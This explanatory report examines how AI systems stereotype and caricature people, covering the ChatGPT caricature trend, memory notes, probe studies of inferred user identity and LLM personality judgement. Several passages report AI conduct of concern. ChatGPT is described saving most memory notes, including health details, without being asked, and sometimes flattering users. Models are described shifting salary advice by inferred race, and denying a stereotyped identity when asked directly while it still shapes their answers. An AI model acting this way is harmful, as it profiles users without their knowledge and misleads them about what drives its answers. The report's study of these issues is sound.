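# Bias and caricature in AI systems that describe people by personality or cultural type

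## What does it mean for an AI system to caricature a person?

AI systems now often describe people, including their users, imagined voters and the populations of whole countries. In this report, a *portrait* is any such description that a model writes, draws, stores or acts on. One way a portrait can be wrong is caricature, which makes someone seem more typical of a category, such as a job, nationality or personality type, than they really are. Psychologists studied this error in human judgement long before chatbots existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

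In February 2026 many people uploaded a photo to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and asked, as a joke, for a caricature of themselves and their job "based on everything you know about me". Citizen Digital's *AI Watch* (2026) dates the craze to the first week of that month. By 9 February, users had put 2.6 million of the pictures on Instagram alone, according to a security analyst cited by The New Daily (2026). Interest continued into early December, when *ChatGPT Roast Trend* (Kumar, 2026) described users asking the chatbot to mock them based on their past conversations.

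The pictures mixed uploaded photos, details from earlier conversations, and invented details. In TechRadar's *I tried the new ChatGPT caricature trend and was shocked*, a technology reporter supplied only a photo for the face. The chatbot already had the reporter's job and a liking for books and coffee from earlier conversations. It also had an old description of the reporter's office, so the picture showed a window with two familiar-looking dogs outside. The mug marked "Press" was made up. In *What's with the AI caricatures taking over social media feeds?*, an Auckland makeup artist told Saadi that her picture was fairly accurate because she had used ChatGPT for her business's Instagram page. Users with little chat history had to type in the details themselves.

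*5 Times The ChatGPT AI Caricature Viral Trend Went Horribly Wrong* (Mukesh, 2026) describes several caricatures that went badly wrong. A picture of a director in education included a chainsaw, a tool she had never used. A male fitness personality received a picture of a woman with a child. A cryptocurrency influencer who asked for a caricature "as an American man" received a picture of a fat man surrounded by burgers, pizza and fries.

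These mistakes differ in kind. No common belief about teachers involves chainsaws, so that picture is a blunder. The burgers are a stereotype, which the influencer's prompt invited by naming the category. The "Press" mug is a milder stereotype, since reporters in cartoons own such mugs whether or not this reporter does. The Spinoff's *There's some scary stuff lurking beneath your funny AI caricatures* (2026) describes the same pattern across many pictures: phones and coffee for people in public relations, kettlebells and protein shakes for gym-goers, and the same giant heads for everyone. The chatbot often exaggerated what its subject shared with everyone else in the trade, whereas a human caricaturist exaggerates what sets one person's face apart.

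ChatGPT may also flatter people. Tom Hovey, who runs an AI consultancy, told Saadi that it reflects "the best version of yourself". All of this evidence is anecdotal. People post the results that are uncannily accurate or amusingly wrong, so we can't estimate an error rate from Instagram.

### Who is in the portrait, and who can check it

The caricature trend is the easy case because users ask for the portrait and can check it against their own appearance. But a model often acts on a picture of the user that nobody requested. Someone who asks for an exercise plan and mentions grandchildren might get a plan for a frail retiree, though many grandparents are around fifty and fit. Researchers call it *implicit personalization* when a model adapts its answer to an identity guessed from cues. The user sees only the exercise plan and may never learn about the guess behind it.

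A model can also answer a survey in place of a person. Researchers give it a description of a respondent, ask it the survey's questions, and treat its replies as an estimate of that respondent's answers, which the respondent has no chance to correct. They hope this will be cheaper than interviewing people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tests this practice.

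Finally, a model can portray a group without portraying any particular person. *GLEaN* (2026) makes these group portraits visible by generating more than 1,000 images for a prompt such as "a nurse" or "an immigrant" and blending them into one face. The blend shows what the images have in common but hides how much they vary. Judging whether it is fair requires facts about real nurses or immigrants, because one person's failure to match it doesn't show that it misrepresents the group.

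### Where a model's picture of people comes from

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually follows slightly more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model predicts text very well. The University of Melbourne's *About ChatGPT* describes an early version of ChatGPT as "a super powerful predictive text device".

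This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true of the person it describes. If texts about farmers mention tractors far more often than violins, the model is more likely to mention tractors than violins when describing any farmer, including one who plays the violin, unless the prompt suggests otherwise.

A model trained only to predict text makes a poor assistant, since it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions carried out well and on people's judgements of which answers are better. This stage, called *post-training*, produces the model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT.

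What the model then writes about someone also depends on the text it receives at that moment. A *persona* is a description of a person that the model is told to answer as or writes itself. A *user profile* is information about the user that arrives with the question, such as age, occupation or country. Given "a retired nurse from Leeds", the model should talk like the nurse if the description is a persona, and to the nurse if it is a user profile. *Memory* consists of notes about a user that a chatbot saves and uses in later conversations. Hovey suspects that many people don't know ChatGPT does this by default.

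### Traits and types

Psychologists have two main ways of describing personality that a model could use. One is by *traits*, which people have to different degrees. The most widely accepted set is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the version used in *Personality traits across countries* (Kajonius and Mac Giolla, 2017), a person answers 120 questions, and each of the five scores combines six narrower ones. Extraversion, for instance, includes friendliness, cheerfulness and assertiveness. The scheme is open to dispute. The paper mentions a study of indigenous farmers in the Amazon that found only two of the five traits.

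A *type* is a discrete category of people. For example, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, popular in offices and on dating profiles, splits each of four scales in two and gives each person one of sixteen four-letter codes.

Cutting the scale from extraversion to introversion into two types discards how far a person leans either way. One form of the test has 21 questions on this scale, according to *Teaching Beliefs on Developmentally Appropriate Practice Among Chinese Preschool Teachers*, including one that asks whether you are usually a "good mixer" or "rather quiet and reserved". Suppose that every answer counts the same, and that Anna picks the sociable answer 11 times, Ben 10 times and Clara all 21 times. Anna and Clara are classed as extraverts and Ben as an introvert, even though Anna's score is ten points from Clara's and only one from Ben's. A model that is told only that Ben is "an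 introvert" cannot recover his ten sociable answers, and will presumably fill the gap with whatever people have written about introverts.

Cases like Anna and Ben's are not unusual. Even Team Technology's *Myers Briggs Criticisms*, a consultancy's fairly sympathetic page, acknowledges that the scores form a single peak, with most people near the middle, where the cutoff between types lies.

This is also why people change type when they take the test again. One changed answer turns Anna into an introvert. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* cites an experiment in which only 47% of participants got the same four letters after five weeks, and 61–78% kept any given letter. Defenders of the test cite higher agreement. *Mind to move*, a study of runners that used the test, cites 84–96% agreement per letter over four weeks, with a median of 90%, and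 correlations of 0.83 to 0.97 between the two sets of scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The Myers & Briggs Foundation attributes the complaint about reliability to trait theorists, who favour continuous scales.

But the favourable figures are weaker evidence for the types than they seem. If each letter has a 90% chance of staying the same on a retest, and the letters change independently, only about two thirds of people keep all four. A high correlation between scores is evidence that the scale is stable, which is a reason to report the score instead of the letter.

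### Countries as numbers

Researchers also describe cultures with a few scores. Since 1981, the World Values Survey has repeatedly asked people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics, trust and other topics. Researchers average the answers by country and often reduce them to two scores, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. They can then plot each country as a point on a map of the two scores. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, used surveys of IBM employees from around 1970 to score countries on four dimensions. *Power distance* is how far people accept that power is unequal, and *uncertainty avoidance* is how uneasy they are with the unpredictable. The other two are individualism versus collectivism, and "masculinity", by which he meant valuing competition over care. Later versions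 added long-term orientation and indulgence.

Such scores are useful for comparing countries, but they reveal little about any one citizen, as Hofstede himself warned. Statisticians call inferring an individual's traits from a group's average the *ecological fallacy*. How misleading the inference is depends on how much people differ within a country, and in personality they differ enormously. Kajonius and Mac Giolla compared 130,602 people from 22 countries on 30 traits and found that country accounted for less than 2% of the variation. That figure may be too low, because their respondents were volunteers with an average age of 28 who took an English questionnaire online, and such people may well be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. Values may also differ between countries more than personality does. Still, the true figure would have to be far higher for nationality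 to be a good guide to an individual's personality.

Wang's experiment shows a language model making this leap. Two small models from 2024 answered 42 questions from the European Social Survey on behalf of real respondents in 30 countries. When the description gave only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between one model's simulated country averages and the real ones was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further detail about the respondent brought no consistent gain. Within a country, though, the simulated answers hardly tracked those of the real respondents. The typical correlation never rose above 0.028, while a simple statistical prediction from five demographic facts reached 0.21.

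There is good reason to doubt that common beliefs about national personality are accurate. Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005), in *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, had 3,989 people, mostly students, rate the typical member of their own culture on 30 scales. They compared these ratings with the average personality scores of real members, taken both from self-reports and from ratings by people who knew them well. Within each culture, the pooled beliefs were very stable, and men and women gave nearly the same picture, but the beliefs did not match the measurements, with a median correlation of 0.04. Canadians and Americans, for example, had similar measured profiles but almost opposite images of themselves. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*, a later review, reports that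 northern and southern Italians also have similar measured profiles, although they are widely believed to differ.

A serious objection is that people may rate themselves against their compatriots, so a nation of extraverts would score as average. Terracciano and colleagues reply that the measured averages do differ between countries, and that self-reports and ratings by outside observers largely agree on those differences, which would be surprising if this effect had erased them. They also don't think all stereotypes are baseless, since the belief that women are warmer and men more assertive fits small measured differences.

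National stereotypes may come partly from language, if they do not come from personality. Snefjella, Schmidtke and Kuperman (2018), in *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, searched 40 million tweets for the words and emojis most distinctive of Canadians and of Americans, then asked people to judge the personality of someone who used them. The judgements closely resembled the familiar stereotypes. The study does not establish that the language caused the stereotypes, and it did not involve language models. But language models learn from text, and it seems quite possible that a model would learn the personality suggested by a nation's writing instead of its citizens' actual personalities.

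### Names for the distortions

A *stereotype* is a belief about a group that someone applies to a member regardless of the evidence about that person. For example, a host might pour whisky for a Scottish guest who has just said they don't drink. A *caricature* is a portrait, and it can start from something true. A retirement speech might describe an accountant who liked a tidy ledger and also raced motorbikes as someone who lived for spreadsheets.

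The remaining terms concern groups. *Exaggeration* makes the average difference between groups larger than it is among real people. We talk as if the average teenager gets up seven hours later than the average pensioner, when the true gap might be two or three hours. Terracciano and colleagues found that people's beliefs put the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points above the typical Indonesian in conscientiousness, on scales where ten points is one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. The largest gap between any two cultures in observers' ratings was 8 points.

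*Flattening* makes the members of one group seem more alike than they are. A football fan may see all of a rival club's supporters as loudmouths, though they vary as much as the supporters of the fan's own club. *Compression* makes the averages of different groups or societies seem more alike than they are. Someone who judged the world's breakfasts by one international hotel chain would conclude that people in Osaka and Naples eat much the same thing.

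A model can't both exaggerate and compress the gap between the same two groups on the same question, but it can exaggerate the gap between young and old while compressing the gap between Japan and Sweden. Flattening can occur with either. In Wang's main simulation, answers within a country were flattened, spreading only about 0.6 times as widely as the real ones. The country averages were compressed, spreading only about a quarter as widely as the real averages. A researcher who checked only whether the countries were in roughly the right order would have missed both problems.

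## What does a chatbot record and assume about its user?

A chatbot can hold information about its user in two places. One is its memory, which contains notes that users can open and delete. The other is the model's internal activity during a conversation, which may contain unstated guesses about the user's age or gender. Researchers can read the notes but can detect the guesses only indirectly, and the evidence about the guesses is much less settled.

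### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT saves some notes because users ask it to and others because a detail might be useful later. In one example, it saved a user's remark, "I prefer work life balance", without being asked to.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, almost all in the United States and Europe, to find out which kind is more common. The users donated their histories after obtaining them under the GDPR, the European data protection law that lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The files show each time ChatGPT used its memory tool, so the researchers could match every note to the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

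They then searched the matching messages for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory". Only 84 messages (4%) contained one, so they concluded that ChatGPT had saved the other 96% of notes unprompted. The search probably missed some requests, because the phrases listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. But only a huge number of missed requests would change the conclusion.

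The researchers gave definitions to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and had it label every note. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the notes. It put 7% of the notes in the law's especially sensitive categories, most often health. Just over half of users had at least one sensitive note, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 English notes by hand. They agreed with each other 88% of the time but with GPT-4o only 74%, so the 28% is a rough figure.

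GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of the notes. Some are intimate, such as "User has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". But the category is too broad to show that half of ChatGPT's notes are about people's inner lives. Nearly three quarters of the psychological notes recorded a "desire", which covers any preference, wish or goal, so a taste for spicy food would presumably count.

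Agreement on the psychological labels looks better, averaging 96% between the two researchers and 93% between them and GPT-4o across several categories. But most of these categories are rare. For example, only about 1% of all notes concerned the user's understanding of non-literal language, so a labeller who never used that category would still be right about 99% of the time.

### Faithful to the conversation or to the person?

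Dash and colleagues conclude that the notes mostly represent the conversations faithfully, and their abstract describes 84% of the notes as directly grounded in what the user said. But the 84% measures shared wording. On average, 84% of the words in a note also appear somewhere in the user's history, which includes earlier notes written by ChatGPT. The overlap is 63% with the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% with the message that prompted the note. Shared words are also weak evidence of shared meaning. For example, "User likes his job" overlaps in wording with "I wish I liked my job", which implies the opposite.

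The researchers also ran a more convincing test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each note followed from the user's history. It rated 77% of the notes as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Two researchers checked 50 of these ratings and agreed with about 94% of them. Some of the 9% came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to, so those notes may be supported too.

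But a note can be well supported by the conversation and still reveal little about the person. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the user could have been making a playlist for someone else. A bigger problem is that what people tell chatbots is an unrepresentative sample of their lives. Imagine a nurse who uses ChatGPT only for shift rotas and questions about medication. Every note about her might be accurate, but together they would caricature her by describing only her job. We don't know how often this happens, because the study compared the notes with the conversations, not with how users see themselves.

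The researchers also built a tool, Attribution Shield, for people who want to reveal less. It uses open models to predict what ChatGPT might save from a question, then suggests a less personal wording. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewrites less revealing than the originals. Two of the researchers thought the answers stayed useful in about nine cases out of ten. These results are promising, but the test was small, and the tool only addresses written notes. A model might still guess something about the user because the new question mentions cannabis.

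### How to detect a guess

Researchers call a language model's inferences about its user a "user model" (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether stereotypes influence these inferences. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations between simulated users and three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

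Each simulated user starts with a greeting that may state an age group, gender, race or income level. The user then asks for advice six times, about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. In the neutral conversations, the topics include bread, water and watching movies. In the stereotypical ones, every item is associated with the same group, as miso soup is with Asian people, beer with men, and going to the mall with teenagers. Most of the 404 items come from social science articles. Some reflect real preferences, so guessing a user's group from them isn't always unreasonable.

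Developers may have trained the model to avoid direct questions such as "What is my race?" To discover the model's guess, the researchers therefore also made requests that depend on the user's identity without asking for it, such as "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture."

Their next measure was *surprisal*. They added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the race of this user is", and recorded the probability *p* that the model gave to each possible group as the next words. Surprisal is −log *p*, so more probable words have lower surprisal. The group with the lowest surprisal counts as the model's guess. This method always produces a guess, even if the model has no real basis for one. In Llama's neutral conversations, low income had lower surprisal than high income every time.

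The last measure was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activity. A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of steps called layers. A probe for gender has a set of weights for each possible answer. It scores an answer by multiplying each number in the list by the matching weight, then adding up the results and a constant. The score for answer *c* is *w<sub>c</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>c</sub>*, where *h* is the list of numbers, *w<sub>c</sub>* is the set of weights and *b<sub>c</sub>* is the constant. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on examples whose answers they already know.

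A very accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information, or that it has formed any picture of the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Chen and colleagues trained in 2024 on conversations written by language models. Those probes identified attributes such as age and gender with 94–98% accuracy. But a classifier given only words and word fragments, with no language model involved, reached 76–90%, even when it was trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's. Much of the probes' accuracy could therefore come from wording, though the paper doesn't show that the model lacks a picture of the user.

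Neplenbroek and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their probes only on greetings. Some greetings stated an identity, and the others, such as "Hi, how are you?", were labeled "no information". None mentioned miso soup, so if a probe classes someone as Asian after they ask about it, the model's internal activity has come to resemble its activity after "I am an Asian person".

### When the user states no identity

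The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the probe picked each group when users had not stated an identity. The first figure in each cell is for neutral conversations and the second is for conversations that fit a stereotype of that group.

| Group | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7 → 99 | 0 → 25 | 0 → 0 |
| Black | 28 → 87 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 0 |
| Hispanic | 0 → 89 | 0 → 54 | 0 → 5 |
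| White | 8 → 26 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Women | 36 → 93 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 |
| Men | 61 → 72 | 0 → 11 | 2 → 11 |

Stereotypical topics shifted Gemma's readings a lot, Llama's moderately and OLMo's very little. Gemma's figures need some caution because, even in neutral conversations, its probes classed every user as a child and 96% as either male or female. A probe trained on greetings may give fairly arbitrary readings six exchanges later. The difference between stereotypical and neutral conversations is therefore better evidence than the figure for either kind alone.

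When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in under 3% of answers, but indirect questions revealed more. After stereotypically Hispanic topics, Llama referred to the user as Hispanic in 34% of its answers to indirect questions about race, compared with none after neutral topics. After stereotypically Asian topics, it referred to the user as Asian in 26% of these answers, compared with 2% after neutral topics. One user who had never mentioned a family background got a festival story with Korean street food and K-pop.

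### When the user's own words clash with the stereotype

It is harder to excuse a model for drifting away from an identity the user has stated than for what may just be a bad guess about a user who has said nothing. In another set of conversations, the user stated one identity and then discussed things associated with a different group.

Gemma often drifted from the identity users had stated. When users introduced themselves as men and then talked about stereotypically female interests, the probe classed them as men only 56% of the time, compared with almost 100% after neutral topics. When users said they were white but had stereotypically Asian interests, it classed them as Asian 68% of the time, but stereotypically white interests barely changed the readings for Asian or Black users.

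Llama retained a stated race much better, but it also did poorly on gender. For women who discussed stereotypically male topics, the probe's accuracy fell from 91% to 55%.

Some of this bias appeared in Gemma's answers. In the gender conversations, it mentioned the stereotyped gender instead of the stated one in 8–26% of its answers to indirect questions. It also became less likely to repeat what users had told it. It correctly answered "What is my race?" for 72% of Black users after neutral topics, but for only 18–34% after topics associated with other races. Steering the model's internal activity towards the stated identity corrected many of these errors.

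### Names and other small cues

Many people give a chatbot their name. It may appear in a greeting or a CV, or the chatbot may have it stored in memory. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 900 names from 30 countries on four open models and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model. They compared each answer with the model's answer to the same question without a name, to separate the effect of the name from the model's usual cultural leanings.

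The models made substantial assumptions about users' cultures from their names, and some countries' names had stronger effects than others. When several countries shared a name, the models tended to associate it with one dominant country, so someone from a smaller country could get suggestions for a culture that isn't theirs. Even when the country is right, a name is weak evidence of how someone lives. For example, a woman called Priya may have grown up in Leeds and have no interest in Bollywood.

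These models are small or old, and newer ones may not make the same guesses. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) included GPT-5.2, a leading commercial model at the time, in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They put a first name in a line that imitated a saved memory, then asked the model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The names had strong statistical links to one group, but GPT-5.2 classed users with Black-associated names as Black only 9–36% of the time, depending on the list of names. When the only clue was a past conversation with a Black user, it did so less than 2% of the time. With no clue, it usually chose "unknown", whereas Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 nearly always chose White.

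That looks like progress, but the test relies on the model's answers to direct questions, which the 2025 experiments showed can miss a lot. Outside researchers can't train probes on GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't release its internals. There is some evidence that the model's guesses about users affect its answers. For the same question, GPT-5.2 recommended a starting salary $1,239 higher on average when it had classed the user as Black than when it had classed them as White. There was no similar effect on its medical or legal advice.

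Chatbots seem to guess a user's country more easily than their race. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and several open models on conversations with users from ten countries. From a single clue, such as a French shop or phone number, the best models named the country correctly about 80% of the time. With two clues, they were almost always right. Yet they often failed to use local units when answering questions about things such as temperature. The larger models mostly used local units when told to work out the user's background first.

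A model's reply to "Who am I?" can be misleading about whether the user's identity affects its other responses. Gemma and Llama declined to name an identity that still affected their stories, while the models in this experiment could name a country and then respond without taking it into account.

A chatbot's answers also depend on the kind of clue it gets about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared names, explicit statements and chat histories across seven models, and found that the most explicit clues produced the strongest bias. In the experiments by Tonneau and colleagues, the way a prompt signalled race changed the answers more than which race it signalled. A study that uses only names, or only statements like "I am a Black man", may therefore reveal little about ordinary chats.

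### What real conversations give away

The best evidence on ordinary chats comes from Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. They used real people's conversations with language models and what those people had reported about themselves. They asked Kimi K2.6, a powerful open model, to guess seven attributes of each user from a single conversation, and it replied for nearly 7,500 conversations.

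Kimi did badly. Always picking the most common group would have done at least as well on every trait except gender and English proficiency. Kimi scored 59 out of 100 for gender, against 50 for this simple rule, and 33 for education, against 60. It tended to assume that users were male, under 35 and native speakers of English. Linear probes on two smaller models also performed poorly, though generally better than chance.

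These results suggest that the templated conversations exaggerate how much models infer about users in practice. Real people each have a mix of interests, and most of what they ask fits no stereotype.

A model may not need to guess who someone is to treat groups differently. The researchers added questions about salaries, health and other matters to the end of the conversations, and found that the earlier topic predicted the answers better than the user's demographic group did. Talk of luxury travel raised salary recommendations, and talk of job hunting lowered them. Younger people discussed job hunting more, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations, even if the model never inferred their age. But topic is only part of the explanation, since accounting for it typically reduced the influence of demographic traits by only about 14%. The differences between groups were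 small, at most $571 in recommended salary.

This study may underestimate what a chatbot can infer in everyday use. Its participants came from data-labelling platforms, and many of them had to discuss an assigned theme. More importantly, the model was given one conversation at a time, whereas a chatbot with memory can draw on months of them. Dash and colleagues found a name in the notes of roughly six users in ten. A saved name can affect ChatGPT's answers about salaries or holidays long after the user mentioned it.

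## How accurately can a language model judge personality?

A model's guess about a user's personality is harder to check than a guess about their country, which is either right or wrong. Personality traits come in degrees, and the guess is usually scored against the person's own answers to a questionnaire.

Researchers get trait scores from a model in two main ways. The first is to give it something the person wrote or did and ask for numbers. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, to rate Facebook posts from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits. The second is to have the model fill in a personality questionnaire as it predicts the person would, and score it as usual. Both methods differ from simulating someone whose full questionnaire the model has, because the model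 isn't given any of the person's real survey answers.

Researchers compare the model's personality scores with each person's self-report. Asking people whether a description fits them would be a poor test, since people often accept inaccurate ones.

Two common measures of accuracy are correlation and mean absolute error. Correlation shows whether the model puts people in the right order, and a negative correlation means the order is at least partly reversed. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's scores and people's own. If three people rate their extraversion at 2, 3 and 4, a model that gives them 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect correlation but an error of one point. A model that gives everyone a 3 has a lower error, 0.67, even though it doesn't distinguish between them.

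### Early results

Peters and Matz used data from 1,000 adults who had answered a 100-question personality test and posted at least 200 Facebook updates. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored the updates in batches of 20, and the researchers averaged the scores. The average correlation with the adults' own test results was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so even GPT-4's scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in people's test results.

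That was still impressive at the time, because nobody had trained these models for the task. Earlier systems built specifically to infer personality from Facebook posts had averaged 0.37. Friends didn't do much better either. Facebook friends of 68 of the users had rated them on a ten-question test, and those ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the self-reports. The group was small and the test very short, but the result suggests that 0.3 is better than it sounds.

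Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, got less encouraging results. They asked GPT-4 and four small open models to decide whether stream-of-consciousness essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts each showed a given trait. All five models got a short prompt, and the four open models also got a richer one with a description of the trait, typical behaviours and lists of adjectives. This made 135 combinations of model, prompt, dataset and trait.

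The researchers calculated one F1 score for texts with the trait and one for texts without it. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the relevant texts and wrongly flags few others. Of the 135 combinations, 13 reached 0.5 on both scores. That is a very low standard, since tossing a coin would score about 0.5 on both if half the texts showed the trait.

The model Phi-3 failed to give a usable answer for more than 80% of the essays with the short prompt, but always gave one with the richer prompt. However, richer prompts also made models more inclined to find the trait, so they recognised more of the people who had it and misjudged more of those who didn't. This may be partly because the template describes at length what counts as having the trait but gives only adjectives for its absence. The bias was useful in one case, where the model Mistral had been missing many agreeable Facebook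 users. The richer prompt brought both of its F1 scores to about 0.6, the most balanced result in the study.

These tests were hard for reasons unrelated to the models. Half of the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer, too little to judge anyone well, and a yes-or-no answer discards the same information as a personality type does. But the tendency to say yes has also appeared in other research. Di Cursi and colleagues describe an experiment with 155 Czech participants in which GPT-4 often rated people "high" on a trait and rarely "low". The participants' partners, and outside raters who read the same texts, did better.

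### Forty-six online shoppers

People reveal less about themselves by shopping than by writing, or at least less directly. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) at the bank JPMorganChase tried to infer personality from Amazon browsing. They also built a prototype banking app that uses such inferences to choose which offers and financial tools to show.

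The data covered 46 people, with an average of about six shopping sessions and 275 actions each. At each step, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, first identified the alternatives on the page, then inferred what the shopper's choice might reveal. When someone picked the scent "Cashmere Vanilla" in a tasselled ceramic holder, for example, the model inferred that they valued "subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony". It then combined up to 50 of these inferences into a persona.

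The researchers estimated Big Five scores from the persona both directly and by having the model answer a 90-item questionnaire as the shopper. The table compares the errors, measured on a scale from 1 to 5, with those of much simpler methods.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 1.495 |
| A score of 3 for everyone | 1.022 |
| Direct scoring by the model | 0.945 |
| Questionnaire answered by the model | 0.945 |
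| Published population averages for everyone | 0.836 |
| Seven interpretations combined | 0.762 |
| These 46 shoppers' own averages for everyone | 0.662 |

Both standard methods did worse than ignoring the shopping data and giving everyone the published averages. The average correlation was −0.008 for direct scoring and −0.103 for the questionnaire. Chen and colleagues call these predictions "anti-correlated" with personality, but the first figure is practically zero and the second is too small to mean much with 46 people. It is safer to conclude that the model showed no sign of telling the shoppers apart.

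Chen and colleagues attribute inaccurate personality judgments to what they call *persona bias*, in which the model settles on a familiar character, such as the careful shopper who is an anxious introvert, and gives the person scores to match. Someone who compares three bicycle lights before buying one could be anxious, conscientious, short of money or just keen on bicycles. People also shop in a hurry, get distracted by promotions and make choices they wouldn't repeat an hour later, so a single coherent story about them is likely to be wrong.

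This explanation is plausible and fits the report's definition of caricature well, but the correlations don't establish it. They would also be near zero if Amazon browsing contained almost no information about personality, however the model interpreted it. Persona bias is more useful for explaining why the model's estimates were so far from the average when it had so little evidence.

### Seven interpretations instead of one

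In the first of the remedy's three steps, the model writes seven different personalities that could each explain the same shopping. The prompt includes instructions to separate facts from interpretation and to consider whether the opposite extreme of a trait would explain the evidence equally well.

Second, each interpretation includes a score for every trait and a rating of the evidence for it as strong, moderate or weak. The method weights each score using both this rating and the overall quality of the interpretation.

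Third, the method averages the seven scores and pulls the result toward the published population average. The pull is stronger when the evidence is weaker. For one trait, the final score is

(Σ *w<sub>h</sub>* *s<sub>h</sub>* + *α* *π*) / (Σ *w<sub>h</sub>* + *α*)

where *s<sub>h</sub>* is the score from interpretation *h*, *w<sub>h</sub>* is its weight, *π* is the population average, *α* is the strength of the pull, and Σ means adding up over all seven interpretations.

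One example is the extraversion of someone who reads dozens of reviews before buying anything. The population average of 3.2 comes from the study, and the other numbers here are invented.

| Interpretation | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious introvert | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Thrifty planner | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Solitary hobbyist | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cautious parent | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
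| Bored browser | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sociable host | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Generous friend | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The anxious introvert alone would give a score of 2, while the weighted average of the seven scores is 7.1 / 3.0, or about 2.4. If *α* is 2, the final score is (7.1 + 2 × 3.2) / (3.0 + 2) = 2.7. If weaker evidence halves every weight and raises *α* to 4, the final score becomes (3.55 + 4 × 3.2) / (1.5 + 4), or about 3.0.

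With this method, the error fell to 0.762 and the average correlation rose to +0.103. Chen and colleagues describe this as closing 88% of the gap between random guessing and the shoppers' own averages, but assigning everyone the published averages already closes 79%.

It is also unclear which part of the method helped. Pulling wild guesses toward a sensible average almost always reduces their error, and the two standard methods did not do this. A fairer comparison would have made the same adjustment to the single interpretation. The method still did worse than giving all 46 people their group's average, which requires knowing their answers in advance but no insight into any individual.

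A sample of 46 is too small to establish much. A correlation for a single trait would have to reach about 0.29 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and the highest correlation, for extraversion, was 0.28. The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation runs from −0.05 to +0.26, so the true figure could be zero or nearly as good as the Facebook result. Even a true correlation of 0.103 would account for only about 1% of the differences between people. For emotional stability, the correlation stayed negative even with seven interpretations.

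### When models do better

Language models judge personality best from people talking about their own lives. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, gave seven commercial models transcripts of people either saying whatever was on their minds or keeping daily video diaries. The models' scores matched self-reports about as well as ratings by other people usually do, or better. Averaging the scores of all seven models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which makes it harder to dismiss them as an artifact of questionnaires.

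The University of Michigan's press article *Say what's on your mind* says the study covered just over 160 people. It also says AI can match self-reports better than friends and family do, but later acknowledges that the study didn't test this. The comparison uses typical figures from other research, so the participants' own friends might have done better or worse. Similar material seems to work for mental health. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, models' ratings of symptoms had an average correlation of 0.42 with self-reports, close to the usual figure for ratings by people who know the person.

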